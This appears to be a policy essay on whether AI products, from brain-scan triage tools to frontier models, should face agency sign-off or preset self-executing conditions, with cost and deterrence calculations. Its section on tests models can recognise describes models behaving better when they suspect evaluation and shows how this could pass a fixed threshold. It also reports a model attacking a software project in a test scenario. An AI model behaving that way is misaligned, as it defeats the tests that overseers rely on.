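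*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether approval regulation, which it defines as compulsory testing combined with an agency's power to refuse, could work for AI. The power to refuse makes companies test more, because the agency generally demands stronger evidence than a company would need to convince itself. Companies that expect to seek approval again also want a good reputation with the agency.

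They add that most of the cost comes from the tests, not the agency's decision. A self-executing approval that kept the same tests might therefore save less than its supporters hope. It would also give a company little reason to do more than the required tests.

But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI is ready for approval regulation. It's hard to say what counts as a new product when anyone with access to a model's files can retrain it or connect it to new tools. Regulators also can't yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and they see much less of what happens inside an AI company than inside a bank. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out adopting approval regulation later. Drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale, and review before sale came three decades later.

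Much of their criticism applies to self-executing approval too. If nobody can write a test that reliably measures the danger, an official can at least consider other evidence and refuse, whereas a self-executing rule would approve any model that met the preset score.

### When a wait is worth its cost

A wait is worthwhile when the expected harm that a review prevents exceeds the cost of the delay:

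*p* × *r* × *H* > *D* × *B*

Here *p* is the chance that the product has a serious fault, *r* is the chance that the review catches it, *H* is the harm the fault would do if it weren't caught, *D* is the delay in days, and *B* is the benefit users and the company lose each day.

Suppose an update to the program that flags bleeding on brain scans has a 2% chance of a serious fault that would do $20 million of harm, and reviewers would catch it half the time. The review would prevent $200,000 of expected harm. If each day of delay costs $5,000, the average 141-day wait for a 510(k) clearance would cost $705,000, so it wouldn't be worthwhile. For a first version with a 20% chance of the same fault, the review would prevent $2 million of expected harm, so the wait would be worthwhile. All of these figures except the 141 days are invented.

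For a frontier model, suppose, again with invented figures, that a 30-day review costs $10 million a day and catches half of all serious faults. If a fault would do $1 billion of damage, the amount at which SB 53 treats property damage as catastrophic, the review is worth its cost only if the chance of a fault is above 60%. If a fault would do $100 billion of damage, the review is worth its cost at any chance above 0.6%. People who disagree about frontier models often disagree about how likely a serious fault is and how much damage it would do, and nobody has good data on either.

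The calculation leaves out good products that reviewers wrongly refuse. Counting them would weaken the case for review. The calculation should also count only the harm done before someone notices the fault and stops the harm, so review is more valuable for products that are hard to withdraw.

### Four conditions

Self-executing approval is most likely to work where four conditions hold:

- **Measurable requirements:** a company and an inspector who run the same test get the same answer.
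- **Detectable violations:** officials know whom the rule covers and can find those who break it.
- **Penalties that bite:** breaking the rule costs more than it gains.
- **Reversible harm:** someone can stop the product and repair most of the damage.

### A program that reads brain scans

A narrow medical tool, such as a program that flags bleeds on scans, meets most of these conditions. The company can measure what share of known bleeds the program flags on stored scans, and an inspector can repeat the test on scans the company has never seen. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would require medical AI to match or beat human safety benchmarks. Such a rule would need to specify which humans and which patients, because a program could match the average radiologist overall and still miss more bleeds in children than the radiologist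 does.

Hospitals can detect many of the scan-reading program's mistakes because a radiologist also reads the scans. The triage chatbot is harder to check, since a clinic may never learn that a patient the chatbot told to stay home later had a heart attack. A small company with one product has a strong reason to obey the rules, because losing permission to sell it could end the business. A hospital can switch the scan-reading program off within a day, although this doesn't help a patient whose bleed the program has already missed.

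Preset conditions therefore suit updates to a program that reviewers have already examined. They are riskier for the first version, when nobody knows how doctors will use it.

### Software that ranks job applicants

Lawmakers could easily add a measurable requirement to New York City's hiring law, such as a minimum impact ratio of 0.8. The ratio would cover only one kind of unfairness, but employers and inspectors could both calculate it.

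Detection is the main weakness. If the city had a list of employers that use the software, it could use random checks to estimate how common violations are. If a share *v* of employers break the rule, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *v*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *v* is about 3/*n*, so officials who find no violations can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, that limit is about 1%.

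The law's daily fines could deter many employers if the city caught them, but an employer that expects a discrimination lawsuit over a bad ratio may prefer to risk the fines. The harm to applicants is usually easier to repair than a missed bleed, because an employer can stop using the software and a court can compensate a rejected applicant. But applicants can't seek compensation if they never learn that software rejected them.

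Requiring an agency to approve each employer would overwhelm a small department and wouldn't show how recruiters use the scores afterward. A self-executing rule could work better, but without a register and random inspections, even a strict minimum ratio would mostly bind employers that were already willing to publish.

### Frontier models and tests they can recognize

Frontier models fit the conditions worst. A developer can measure how many software flaws a model finds, but the danger also depends on who uses the model and what defenses they face. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with drugs, where regulators know to look for liver damage and can compare results from thousands of patients. Tests for catastrophes mostly cover what people have already imagined. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, for example, but didn't test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

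A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Carpenter and Ezell raised this possibility in 2024, and more evidence had appeared by late 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reran a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reported that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often described the scenario as a test. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), also describes more signs that the model recognized it was being tested.

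These signs don't prove that the models were hiding anything. But an official who sees only the score can't tell whether the newer Claude models are safer or only behaved better because they suspected a test.

A model that recognizes when it is being tested can meet a preset score without behaving as well in real use. Suppose a law lets a developer release a model if it takes a harmful action in no more than 2% of test tasks. A model that does so in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those, would score about 1% and pass. Running ten times as many tests would only make the misleading 1% more precise. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, although the company did that deliberately.

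Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and compare the results with how the model behaves after release. But a developer that must meet a fixed score has a reason to keep using the test its model passes.

### What 30 clean releases show

Frontier developers are few, and Carpenter and Ezell note that computing providers may notice a large training run. It's harder to find out what happens inside a developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Unclear rules about what companies must report may be part of the reason.

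There are also few releases to check. Suppose officials examine 30 frontier releases at random and find no violations. By the 3/*n* rule, the true violation rate could still be almost 10%, or about 20% if each check catches only half of the violations. To lower that limit to 1%, officials would need 300 reliable checks that found no violations, and by then the earliest results would be for models no longer in use.

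A good record can therefore be some evidence that developers usually follow the rules, but it can't rule out a rare catastrophe. The same would be true under agency sign-off, but officials who must approve each model don't have to infer its safety from the record of earlier ones.

### Whether a $1 million fine would deter

A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. SB 53 doesn't require developers to wait before releasing a model, but suppose a similar law made them hold each new model for 30 days and kept SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If an early release counted as one violation, the fine wouldn't deter a developer that stood to gain more than $1 million by not waiting.

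The smallest company that counts as "large" under SB 53 has revenue of about $41 million every 30 days. If skipping the 30-day wait were worth $5 million to that company and the state caught one violator in four (both figures are invented), the expected value of a $1 million fine would be $250,000, and deterring the company would take a fine of more than $20 million. Even if the state caught every violator, a $1 million fine would deter only a company that gains less than about $33,000 a day from skipping the wait.

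The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that also relies mainly on publication. It has the same $1 million maximum but counts each day as a separate violation, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected fine would be $7.5 million, enough to deter this developer but not one that gains $100 million. Anthropic (2026) suggests penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

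Lawsuits can add to the cost of a violation, so it matters whether meeting the conditions protects a company from them. The Cicero Institute's model bill would limit some damages against companies in its trial program for medical AI. Anthropic argues that following federal rules shouldn't protect a developer from claims under state law. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), Weil and Arnold call such protections a risky bet under uncertainty. If a preset test misses a danger, a company with legal protection has less reason to look for it.

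### Harm that a withdrawal can't undo

Developers can't recall an open model, and switching off a closed one doesn't undo a cyberattack or destroy a biological weapon that the model has already helped someone make.

Carpenter and Ezell also note that a drug that fails its trials can usually sit on a shelf without much risk, whereas someone might steal an unreleased model. A rule that applied only at release, self-executing or not, also wouldn't prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

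### Designs in between

Lawmakers can combine features of the two approaches, and several current proposals do.

Lawmakers could let developers make changes within limits that an agency has approved, as in the FDA's change control plans. *Certified Safe* warns that new abilities can appear suddenly during training, which makes such limits much harder to set for a frontier model. The limits could instead depend on what the new model can do. Anthropic proposes requiring a new safety report when a model is materially more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. Lawmakers could use the same two triggers to decide which updates need a review, although they would have to define "materially" more precisely.

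A notice-and-wait rule would limit the delay. The Cicero Institute's bill sets deadlines of 30 days to check that an application is complete and 90 days to decide on it. An overstretched agency might let the time run out, as it might under the FREE Act. The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to object to a new drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. A power to stop the product later would reduce the risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

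Such a power could become a political weapon, as Cato fears. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to explain the basis for an order and state what would end it. As another safeguard, Anthropic suggests letting an agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. This would stop officials from blocking a model just because they disagreed with the evaluator, but also from correcting an evaluator that was too lenient.

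Outside verification would make the evaluators' judgment even more important. The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed organization to assess them at least every six months. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's proposal wouldn't let an outside evaluator block a release. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees American stockbrokers.

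Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, as makers of other products can. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases, with money from a common industry fund. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke an evaluator's license if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. But it would also protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove another reason for them to be careful.

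Some early evidence suggests that outsiders can find problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which one researcher from METR, a group that evaluates models, spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, but they couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every three months. These two short visits show that such assessments are feasible, but not how well evaluators would work as a routine safeguard.

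Lawmakers could also keep self-executing approval for most AI systems and require sign-off for the most dangerous ones, but it is hard to decide which those are. A limit based on computing power would miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power and catch some harmless ones. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. That could cover models a developer never releases, but it would leave out a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic proposes a test that combines computing power with revenue or research spending. It also suggests adding a capability threshold over time and wants a yearly review of who is covered.

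A law requiring sign-off for these systems may be hard to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws through June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had passed. A narrow exclusion might attract less opposition than a rule for all AI, since it would not affect the brain-scan program or the hiring tool. It would also delay some safe frontier models, but by the earlier calculation, a 30-day delay can be worthwhile even if the chance of a $100 billion disaster is only 1%.
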